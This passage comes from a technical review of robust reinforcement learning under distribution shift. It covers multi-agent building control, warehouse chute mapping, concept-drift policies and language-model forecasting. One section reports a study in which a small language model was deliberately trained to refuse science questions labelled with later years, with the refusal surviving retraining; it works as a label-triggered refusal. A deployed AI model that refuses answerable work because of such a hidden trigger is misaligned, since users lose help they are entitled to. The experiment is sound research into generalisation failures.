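
In the example, the best threshold is 10, which gives 0.9 × 10 − (0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 6) = 6. During training, a separate network learns the best threshold for each state and action.

### Why agents with separate worst cases can miscoordinate

In Qu and colleagues' version of the building task, each zone has its own agent, and all agents receive the same reward. An agent observes its zone's temperature, the outdoor and ground temperatures, the sunshine and the heat from occupants, but not the temperatures of other zones.

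They trained the agents with three existing methods that split a team's value into one value per agent. VDN adds the individual values together. QMIX combines them with a network in which a higher individual value never lowers the team's value. QTRAN learns a separate team value and penalises inconsistencies between it and the sum of the individual values. All three rely on the principle that if each agent picks its own highest-valued action, the team should get its best combination of actions.

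This principle can fail if each agent guards against its own worst case. *Sample-Efficient Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in the Face of Environmental Uncertainty*, for example, studies games in which every agent maximises its own worst-case performance over its own uncertainty set. Qu and colleagues show the problem with two agents, two actions each and two possible environments, here called A and B. The team's values are:

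| Actions of agents 1 and 2 | Environment A | Environment B | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 1 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| 1 and 2 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| 2 and 1 | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| 2 and 2 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 |

The team can guarantee itself 0.7 if both agents choose the same action. In either environment, the team's value is the sum of these individual values:

| | Environment A | Environment B | Worst case |
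|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1, action 1 | 0.0 | 0.2 | 0.0 |
| Agent 1, action 2 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Agent 2, action 1 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Agent 2, action 2 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.4 |

When each agent judges its actions by its own worst cases, agent 1 picks action 2 and agent 2 picks action 1, which together guarantee only 0.6. Each agent has judged one action by environment A and the other by environment B, although only one environment can be real.

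Qu and colleagues fix this by deriving all the individual values from a single environment, the one that is worst for the team. The choice of environment matters because if both agents used A, they would again choose 2 and 1, and if both used B, they would choose 1 and 2, which guarantees only 0.4. The fix works because a rectangular uncertainty set also contains a third environment, which behaves like A after actions 1 and 2 and like B after actions 2 and 1. In that environment, every combination of actions has its worst-case value, so the team's best combination there is also its best robust one.

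Qu and colleagues prove that VDN, QMIX and QTRAN can use a shared worst case in this way if each method can represent the team's values. In the third environment, VDN and QMIX cannot represent these values exactly because agent 1's better action depends on what agent 2 does, so the guarantee may hold only approximately for these two methods.

### How training proceeds

The training procedure is ordinary multi-agent Q-learning with a different target:

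1. Each agent chooses an action from its own observations. The share of random actions falls from 100% to 1% over the first 120,000 steps.
2. The program stores the observations, actions and shared reward in a memory of 10,000 steps, and draws random samples from it.
3. For each sample, it calculates a target from the reward and the next state's value, using the contamination or the total variation formula.
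4. It adjusts all the agents' networks together to bring the team's estimated value closer to the target.

The next state's value comes from an older copy of the networks, which the program refreshes every 25,000 steps. Training lasted 600 one-day episodes, or 172,800 steps, which allows only six refreshes if the 25,000 steps are steps in the building. Each refresh extends the value estimates about one step further ahead. The estimates of all the agents, robust or not, may therefore have covered only about the next half hour. That may be enough to hold a room at a steady temperature, but it limits how much the robust and ordinary objectives can differ.

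The building also violates the fail-state assumption because its rewards are never positive, so a state worth zero would be the best possible state, not the worst. If the next value is equally likely to be −10 or −4, the ordinary expectation is −7, but the contamination formula gives −6.3, which is more optimistic. Qu and colleagues prove that the robust value is a lower limit on the true value in any environment within the set, but this guarantee does not apply if training uses the negative rewards unchanged.

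The agents may still have learned the intended behaviour. Replacing the true lowest value with zero adds the same constant to every action's target, which does not change the ranking of the actions. For total variation, this is true only if the threshold η can be negative. The published formula restricts η to zero or above, so when the values are negative it gives the ordinary −7, with no caution. However, the network that learns η ends in a linear layer, which can produce negative numbers. Adding a constant to all rewards before training would remove the doubt, but the paper describes such a shift only for reporting the results.

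### Results under seasonal and climatic shifts

Qu and colleagues trained the ordinary and robust agents on days 1–200 in Tucson, which has a hot, dry climate. They compared them with a group-robust method, which they call GroupDR and which trained on five climates. For each method they trained five sets of agents with different random seeds, and tested each on 50 days drawn from the test period. Scores are on a scale where 1 means no energy use and perfect temperatures:

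score = (return + 9000) / 9000

The seasonal test used days 400–600 in Tucson. These are the average scores and their standard errors:

| Seasonal shift | VDN | QMIX | QTRAN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.877 ± 0.012 | 0.895 ± 0.008 | 0.816 ± 0.036 |
| GroupDR | 0.624 ± 0.040 | 0.499 ± 0.022 | 0.508 ± 0.048 |
| Robust, total variation | 0.898 ± 0.008 | 0.916 ± 0.006 | 0.861 ± 0.006 |
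| Robust, contamination | 0.869 ± 0.013 | 0.911 ± 0.005 | 0.825 ± 0.028 |

The total variation objective beat ordinary training by 0.02 to 0.05 with all three methods. The contamination objective did slightly worse than ordinary training with VDN and slightly better with the other two.

The shift may have been smaller than its name suggests. The paper identifies days only by number, but if day 1 is 1 January and the count continues into a second year, training covered January to mid-July and the test covered early February to late August. Most of the calendar months in the test would then also appear in the training data.

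For the climatic test, Qu and colleagues kept days 1–200 but moved the agents to Tampa, Honolulu, El Paso, Seattle and New York, in order of increasing difference from Tucson. Their plot of the results shows that the robust agents did better than both the ordinary agents and GroupDR. Scores generally fell as the climate became less like Tucson's, though GroupDR's changed little from city to city.

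The combined test used days 400–600 in New York:

| Combined shift | VDN | QMIX | QTRAN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.440 ± 0.040 | 0.478 ± 0.052 | 0.654 ± 0.066 |
| GroupDR | 0.624 ± 0.056 | 0.383 ± 0.053 | 0.520 ± 0.049 |
| Robust, total variation | 0.627 ± 0.049 | 0.520 ± 0.048 | 0.733 ± 0.026 |
| Robust, contamination | 0.551 ± 0.039 | 0.500 ± 0.075 | 0.682 ± 0.026 |

Both robust objectives improved on ordinary training with every method. Qu and colleagues describe the gain as 10–40%, which roughly matches the total variation results of 9%, 12% and 43%. These percentages depend on the constant of 9,000 in the scoring formula. With 6,000 instead, the same returns would give VDN a gain of 175%. The total variation objective reduced the total penalty, which does not depend on the constant, by 33% for VDN, 8% for QMIX and 23% for QTRAN.

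How the agents' values were combined mattered at least as much as the robust objective. In New York, ordinary QTRAN scored 0.654, higher than the robust versions of VDN and QMIX. Switching from ordinary QMIX to ordinary QTRAN raised the score by 0.18, compared with 0.04 for adding the total variation objective to QMIX. In the seasonal test, however, QTRAN performed worst of the three under ordinary training.

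### How much five training runs can show

Most of the differences between robust and ordinary training are small compared with the variation between runs. Dividing each advantage of total variation by its standard error gives:

| | VDN | QMIX | QTRAN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seasonal shift | 1.5 | 2.1 | 1.2 |
| Combined shift | 3.0 | 0.6 | 1.1 |

With five runs on each side, a difference must be at least about 2.3 standard errors to be significant at the 5% level. Only the VDN result in New York meets this threshold, and none of the six comparisons between contamination and ordinary training does.

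Total variation won all six comparisons, which adds some support. But the six wins are probably not independent, because both tests require agents trained on the same 200 days in Tucson, and the two tables may well describe the same trained agents. If so, the wins come from only three pairs of training experiments, and total variation would win all three by chance one time in eight.

The choice of radius may also have favoured the robust agents. Qu and colleagues trained agents in Tucson with different values of the radius, ρ, and selected one based on its results in Tampa and Honolulu. The robust agents were therefore tuned on two of the shifted climates used in the climatic test, while the ordinary agents had no setting tuned this way. Since contamination is equivalent to a lower discount factor, a fair control would be to train ordinary agents with several discount factors and select one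 using the same two cities.

The tables also don't show how much better the robust agents could have performed, because Qu and colleagues did not train agents in New York to compare them with. A score of 0.733 may be close to the best possible there, because a building in a colder climate needs heating however well the agents control it. A simple thermostat rule would also have been a useful comparison.

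None of the three tests was designed to measure performance in a later year. The differences between Tucson and New York are a poor guide to how Tucson's weather changes from year to year, because the two climates differ far more. Tariffs and occupants may also change in a later year, but these tests keep them fixed. A direct test would train agents on several years of weather in one city, select ρ on the following years and test on the years after those.

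### Why the group-robust baseline did poorly in Tucson

GroupDR scored 0.25 to 0.40 below ordinary training in the seasonal test, although Tucson was one of its five training climates. In New York, its VDN version scored 0.624, far above ordinary VDN's 0.440 and just below the best VDN result of 0.627, but its QMIX and QTRAN versions again scored below ordinary training.

The VDN comparison is the fairest, because the method was designed for VDN and Qu and colleagues adapted it to the other two. *Distributionally Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Dynamic Chute Mapping* (Liu, Iloglu and colleagues, 2025) introduced the method for Amazon warehouses where robots carry packages to chutes. Each chute serves one destination, and a package recirculates if no chute is free for it. Each destination has an agent that requests chutes, and the agents share the goal of keeping the number of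 recirculating packages low.

The mix of destinations changes over the year, so Liu and colleagues sorted four years of records into 21 groups by week number. Because checking all 21 groups at every training step would be slow, they trained a predictor to estimate the worst reward across the groups for each state and action, and used that estimate in place of the actual reward. In their simulations, the method reduced recirculation by 80% on average.

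In the warehouse, the group directly affects the reward because the arriving packages determine how many recirculate. In the building, the climate affects the reward mainly through the next temperatures. The published reward formula contains only the agents' actions and the zone temperatures, so once these are known, the climate makes little or no difference to the reward. A predictor of the worst reward may therefore have had little difference between climates to capture, and GroupDR may have protected against the wrong kind of change.

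GroupDR also had to divide its training among Tucson, Tampa, Honolulu, El Paso and Seattle. If it trained for 600 episodes like the other methods, it had only about 120 days of training in each city. This would lower its score in Tucson and could help it in New York, which was new to all the methods. GroupDR with VDN scored 0.624 in both cities, which fits this explanation. Training ordinary agents on the same five climates would show how much of the result came from the mix of cities and how much from the focus on the worst case.

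GroupDR needed records from five climates, while the robust agents used only Tucson data except to choose the radius. Their near tie in New York therefore does not show that the two approaches are equally effective. An operator with records from only one kind of market or climate could use a robust objective but would have no comparable groups for GroupDR.

### The cost of caution

A robust policy gives up some income if the environment does not change. Suppose a full battery can sell now for €60 or wait for a price that will be €100 or €40 with equal probability. Waiting is worth €70 on average, so an ordinary policy waits. A total-variation radius of 0.2 allows the probability of the high price to fall from 0.5 to 0.3. The worst-case value of waiting is then 0.3 × €100 + 0.7 × €40 = €58, so a robust policy sells immediately. Compared with waiting, selling loses €10 on average if the market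 stays the same and gains €8 on average if the probability of the high price falls to 20%.

A larger radius ρ makes the policy more cautious, but too much caution can reduce the benefit. Qu and colleagues trained teams in the strategy game StarCraft II with several values of ρ, then tested them with random errors in the enemy positions that the agents observed. As ρ grew, the improvement in win rate over ordinary training first increased and then decreased. This experiment disturbed the agents' observations, not the rules of the game, and the paper has no similar curve for buildings.

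They also report that robust training did not necessarily lower performance in the training environment, and that in several cases the robust agents did better there than the ordinary ones. They suggest that robust training reduces the errors that arise when each agent sees only part of the building and acts alone.

This responds to the objection that caution lowers performance, but only for agents that are not yet optimal. If the robust agents did better in the training environment, ordinary training must not have found the best policy, as apparently happened with the Chargax agents trained on 2022 prices. The robust objective may just have made learning easier, for example by shortening the horizon. Better ordinary training could then remove the advantage, and caution would again lower performance.

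The radius is hard to set for a future year because nobody knows how large the change will be. Selecting it on recent years works only if those years differ from the training data about as much as the future year will. In the pumped-storage study, for example, a radius chosen on the calm selection years would probably have been too small for the price crisis. *Factored DRO* (Mu, Chandak and colleagues) mentions two other ways to set it. A designer can measure how much similar datasets have shifted, or calculate the worst distribution that a radius allows and ask an expert whether it is plausible.

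### Narrower uncertainty sets

A designer can also reduce the performance lost to caution by excluding changes that cannot happen. In the battery example, the fail state causes most of the fall in the value of waiting. If the lowest possible price were €40, the worst-case value of waiting would be 0.3 × €100 + 0.7 × €40 = €58 instead of €50. The policy would still sell for €60 at this radius, but at a radius of 0.15 it would wait, whereas with the fail state it would sell.

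For one-step decisions, such as which letter to send a voter before an election, Mu and colleagues separate changes in the context, which describes the voters, from changes in the reward for each action in a given context. Their method sets a separate radius for each, which limits the size of the change it guards against. It did slightly worse than ordinary training when nothing changed and much better when the population shifted strongly.

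They found that using a single radius for changes in both the context and the reward can fail when the reward is only 0 or 1. The worst case then gives the same extra weight to every failure, and training produces the same policy as it would without robustness. Separate radii avoided this in their experiments, one of which trained a policy on voters in one city and tested it in others. Most of these experiments changed the context, so they provide less evidence about changes in the reward.

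Wang, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Distributionally Robust Policy Learning under Concept Drifts*, go further and let only the relation between context and outcome change. They reason that a decision-maker can usually observe a change in the contexts and correct for it directly, but cannot see in advance that the same context has begun to produce different outcomes. Their robust value of a policy π is

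value(π) = average over contexts x of [min over Q of E_Q(reward of π(x) | x)]

where Q can be any outcome distribution whose Kullback–Leibler divergence from the recorded one is at most δ in each context.

This set is smaller than one in which both parts can change, because the divergence of the joint distribution splits into a part for the contexts and a part for the outcomes:

joint divergence = divergence of contexts + average divergence of outcomes given the context

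The worst case in a joint set of the same radius may come entirely from an unfavourable mix of contexts. If the contexts are known to be stable, the policy then guards against a shift that will not happen and loses protection that it needs.

Wang and colleagues compared their method with one based on a joint set, using simulated data with three actions and contexts of five numbers. These are the average worst-case rewards of policies trained on 19,500 records:

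| Radius δ | Only outcomes drift | Contexts and outcomes drift |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.231 | 0.066 |
| 0.1 | 0.168 | 0.062 |
| 0.2 | 0.083 | 0.022 |

The differences are large partly because the table reports the quantity that the narrower method maximises. In a more realistic test, Wang and colleagues changed the outcomes in 100 test datasets in random directions at a radius of 0.1 and recorded the lowest average reward. The narrower method scored 0.217, 7% higher than the joint method's 0.202.

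Another test used records of unemployed people in France who received counselling from either a public or a private agency. The policy chose the agency for each person, and the reward was a job within six months. The narrower method again had the higher worst-case value. The worst cases were calculated from the same experiment's data, so the test does not show how the policies would have done in later years.

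For a battery, the outcome relation changes when €100 goes from being the day's highest price to its lowest. A set of this kind would target that change without also assuming an unfavourable mix of prices. But Wang and colleagues' method covers single decisions, in which the policy cannot influence the next context. A battery's context includes its charge level, which depends on the policy's earlier actions, so changing the policy changes the distribution of contexts.

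For linked decisions, the designer could also narrow the set by keeping the known physics of the building or battery fixed and letting only the exogenous data, such as weather or prices, vary. The worst case could then include an unusually hot afternoon, but not a room that jumps to an impossible temperature within five minutes. Qu and colleagues' sets surround the whole transition, so they do not separate the known physics from changes in weather or prices.

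## Language models trained on recent tasks and tested on later ones

A language model tuned by reinforcement learning is a policy in the same sense as a battery controller. The state is the text so far, the action is the next word or word fragment, and the reward is a score for the finished answer. The model is trained on past tasks, such as exam questions, programming jobs or questions about events with known outcomes. Users then give it tasks from later months, which may involve new software, laws or events.

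Without new data, language models do worse on text written after their training data ends, according to earlier research cited in *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem* (2026). Developers therefore refresh the training with recent tasks. Behdin and colleagues point out that deployed models often keep producing a usable reward. The maker of a coding assistant, for example, can measure how often programmers accept its suggestions. *CLaaS* (Fallah, Naihin and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that updates a model from such experience while the model is in use.

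Refreshing a model prepares it for future tasks only if its improvement on the latest tasks carries over to them. In *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026) constructed a language model whose improvement does not carry over.

### A model with built-in cutoff years

They used Gemma 3 1B, a small model from Google, and multiple-choice questions from the science benchmark ARC-Easy. Each question began with a year label, from 2024 to 2027. The researchers defined three behaviours and fine-tuned the model to imitate 6,753 example answers, mixed in these shares:

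| Behaviour | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 | Share of examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cutoff-2024 | Answers | Refuses | Refuses | Refuses | 80% |
| Cutoff-2025 | Answers | Answers | Refuses | Refuses | 15% |
| Cutoff-2026 | Answers | Answers | Answers | Refuses | 5% |

In every example, the name of the behaviour came before the letter, or before the zero that marked a refusal. These names let the researchers measure how often the model used each behaviour.

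Two rounds of reinforcement learning followed, the first on 500 questions labelled 2025 and the second on 500 labelled 2026. The reward depended only on whether the model chose the correct letter, regardless of the name it gave.

| Stage | Most common behaviour | Its share | Accuracy on 2027 labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| After imitation | Cutoff-2024 | 78% | 0% |
| After training on 2025 | Cutoff-2025 | 81% | 0% |
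| After training on 2026 | Cutoff-2026 | 96% | 0% |

Each round of training raised accuracy on tasks from the year it used, but neither helped with tasks from 2027. Barzdukas and colleagues compare this to whack-a-mole, because developers fix each year's failures only after they appear.

The model does not answer questions labelled 2027 under any of the three behaviours, so changing how often it used each one could not have raised accuracy on those questions. Reinforcement learning mostly switched the model from one existing behaviour to another, although it could have taught the model to ignore the labels, since the questions were of the same kind in every year.

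### Why past reward leaves future behaviour open

In the first round, Cutoff-2025 and Cutoff-2026 gave the same answers and earned the same reward. The model nevertheless adopted mainly Cutoff-2025, which fails a year earlier. The different starting shares can explain this. Barzdukas and colleagues analyse an idealised model in which the behaviours stay fixed and training changes only their shares w, through an adjustable number η for each behaviour:

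wᵢ = exp(ηᵢ) / sum over all j of exp(ηⱼ)

rate of change of ηᵢ = wᵢ × (reward of behaviour i − average reward)

A behaviour with above-average reward grows, and it grows faster if it is already common. If two behaviours earn the same above-average reward, the more common one therefore extends its lead. When Cutoff-2025 starts at 15%, Cutoff-2026 at 5% and a third behaviour at 80%, these equations predict that Cutoff-2025 will approach 100% if training continues long enough. By the time it reaches 81%, the share measured in the experiment, Cutoff-2026 has only about 7%. Cutoff-2025 is then about eleven times as common as Cutoff-2026, up from three times, although its reward was never higher than Cutoff-2026's.

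The argument applies to any training on past data. If two policies act identically on every task up to 2026, they have the same return J in every past year. Recency weighting and group DRO on past years cannot distinguish them, because both policies have the same worst-year return and the same weighted sum of returns under any weights. Held-out tests from those years would not distinguish them either. The battery policy whose training data never included a price of €100 was a simple example.

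Something other than reward then determines what the trained policy does later. If the mixture had included a fourth behaviour that answers in every year, that behaviour would have earned the same reward as Cutoff-2026 in both rounds. With a large enough starting share, it would probably have won, and the model would then have answered the 2027 questions too.

Language model developers can label today's questions with next year's date and reward correct answers, an option battery operators lack because they cannot obtain next year's prices. Barzdukas and colleagues suggest keeping dates out of prompts as far as possible. Neither measure would be enough if a model could infer the date from a task's content, such as the name of a new product.

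### A refusal, not a loss of ability

Random guessing among four options would score about 25%, so the 0% on the 2027 labels reflects refusal rather than a lack of knowledge. In a simpler experiment that shows this more directly, Barzdukas and colleagues attached the labels A and B to identical questions and built a model from two behaviours. The first, called Alice, is to answer under label A and refuse under label B. The second, called Bob, is the opposite.

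Training on label A raised accuracy under that label from 40% to 63% and lowered accuracy under label B from 40% to 0%. Training on label B had the opposite effect. The original model had scored 65%, and forgetting the science would have lowered accuracy under both labels, so the trained model had kept nearly all of its ability but used it only under one label.

The effect also appeared in a larger model and with behaviours other than refusal. With the 27-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3, accuracy rose from 46% to 92% under the trained label and fell from 44% to 0% under the other. In another variant, the unhelpful behaviour was to pick the letter after the correct one, and accuracy under the untrained label fell from 40% to 15%. In a third, the two behaviours had no names and differed in whether the model reasoned in English or Chinese. Training on label B raised accuracy under that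 label from 38% to 87% and lowered accuracy under label A from 55% to 11%.

These variants make the mechanism more credible, but none of them uses years. In the year experiment, the researchers deliberately added the behaviours and chose their starting shares, and the "years" were only labels on undated questions. The result shows that repeated retraining can leave a future failure in place, but not how often this happens in models that weren't built to fail.

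### Forecasting events after the training period

Event forecasting offers more natural evidence. A model estimates the probability of an event, such as a government falling by a certain date, and earns a reward once the outcome is known. The outcomes are exogenous, like prices for a small battery, so an archive of past questions can score any forecaster. The usual measure is the Brier score:

(probability − outcome)²

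where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower is better, and always answering 50% scores 0.25.

Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, trained a model on about 100,000 questions. Some 10,000 came from the prediction market Polymarket, and the rest were synthetic. The model received news headlines with each question. Afifi, Kiulian and colleagues (2026), in *Do Your Own Research*, trained a model to search the web before answering. Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AlphaBet*, also trained a model to search, and had it forecast each event on several dates. All three studies tested on later events:

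| Study | Training data | Test data | Untrained model | Trained model | Other references |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turtel and colleagues | About 100,000 questions | 1,265 later questions | 0.215 | 0.190 | Market: 0.151 |
| Afifi and colleagues | 2,113 questions | 265 later questions | – | 0.254 | Always 50%: 0.250; market: 0.189 |
| Ye and colleagues | 1,028 events, August 2025 to February 2026 | 230 events, March to May 2026 | 0.731 | 0.626 | Equal probabilities: 0.771 |

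The scores in the last row are higher because Ye and colleagues add up the squared errors for all possible outcomes of an event.

Training on earlier events clearly improved forecasts of later ones in the first and last studies, but not in the year-label experiment. Ye and colleagues' model gave the actual outcome the highest probability for 50.5% of events, up from 41.6%. Part of Turtel and colleagues' reported gain may come from combining seven forecasts per question. Without this step, and with only the 10,000 market questions, their best model scored 0.199.

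Afifi and colleagues report that their model beat four leading commercial models, including Claude Opus 4.5, which scored 0.256. All of them scored worse than a constant forecast of 50%. The test questions were chosen to be hard, with market prices between 10% and 90%, but the market still did much better than the models. Calibration improved more clearly, with the average gap between the stated probabilities and how often events happened falling from 0.185 to 0.128. When the models could see the market price, they all scored between 0.186 and 0.215, so such comparisons depend heavily on what information the models receive.

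In *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) trained a model called OpenForecaster on about 52,000 questions written from news articles up to April 2025, then tested it on 302 questions about events from May to August. Scores fell gradually from month to month, but the trained models continued to outscore their untrained versions.

The untrained models declined as well, so this decline doesn't show that the forecasting training became outdated. Later events are further from anything the models learned before their release, and they may have been harder to predict. August had only 47 questions, so chance could easily move that month's accuracy by several percentage points.

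Training on past events can make a model's forecasts worse. When Ye and colleagues applied the OpenForecaster method to their own base model, its Brier score worsened from 0.731 to 0.765. They suggest that the method, which trains on articles chosen in advance, left the model searching too little. The trained model made 8.3 searches and other tool calls per forecast, down from 12.4 before training.

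None of these studies retrained a model on the test months, so the gap to a retrained policy is unknown. The test periods with published dates lasted only three or four months. The results are good evidence that forecasting skill can carry over to the near future, but they provide little evidence about failures that would appear only after a year or more.

### Keeping later answers out of training and tests

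A later test period is useful only if the answers have not leaked into the model or its inputs. In mathematics, for example, a gain on an old benchmark may come from recalling answers. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) reports that a Qwen2.5 model could reproduce the remaining text of more than half the problems in MATH-500, an older benchmark, when given the first 60% of each. *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025) reports similar rates of 58–60% for some models, but only 0–3% on problems from a 2025 competition. In *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026), reinforcement learning with spurious rewards raised scores on MATH-500 but hardly changed them on a benchmark free of leaks.

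Forecasting studies can ensure that a model hasn't memorized outcomes by using only events that happened after its release, as Ye and colleagues did. News articles are harder to control, because publishers update web pages and search engines can misdate them. Ye and colleagues used a fixed archive of dated articles. Chandak and colleagues did too, and excluded articles from the month before each question was resolved. Turtel and colleagues had another language model flag headlines that revealed later information, then removed the affected test questions. Afifi and colleagues searched the live web but blocked prediction-market sites, filtered results by date and had a language model check what remained.

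Even rare leaks can matter when models' scores are close. If leaks turned 50% guesses into certain, correct answers on 1% of questions, the average Brier score would improve by 0.0025. That is small compared with the gain in Turtel and colleagues' study, but more than the 0.002 lead that Afifi and colleagues' model had over Claude Opus 4.5.

Training questions can also leak their answers. More than 40% of the questions that Chandak and colleagues first selected contained the answer. A model trained on 30,000 uncleaned questions became worse at forecasting, perhaps because it learned to look for the answer in the question.

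The choice of which past questions to include can reveal the future. A question about whether something will happen before 2030 can be settled early only if it happens, so a set of settled questions contains too many events that occurred. Turtel and colleagues avoided this by testing only on questions originally scheduled to close by the time they assembled the data.

They also used the strictest split, in which every test forecast is dated after the last training question resolved. Afifi and colleagues require only that test questions resolve later than all training questions. Because their forecasts are dated 7 to 90 days before resolution, the model may have trained on events that happened after a test forecast's date. Chandak and colleagues made design choices using questions from July 2025, in the middle of their test period, although these came from a different newspaper.

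Thinking Machines' *Training LLMs to Predict World Events (Guest Post with Mantic)* reports another large gain, from 38.6 to 45.8 on a scale where 100 is perfect foresight. However, the training questions run from August 2024 to December 2025, and the test questions come from the second quarter of 2025. The model had not seen the test questions, but it had trained on events from later months, so the gain does not show how well it would forecast events after its training period.
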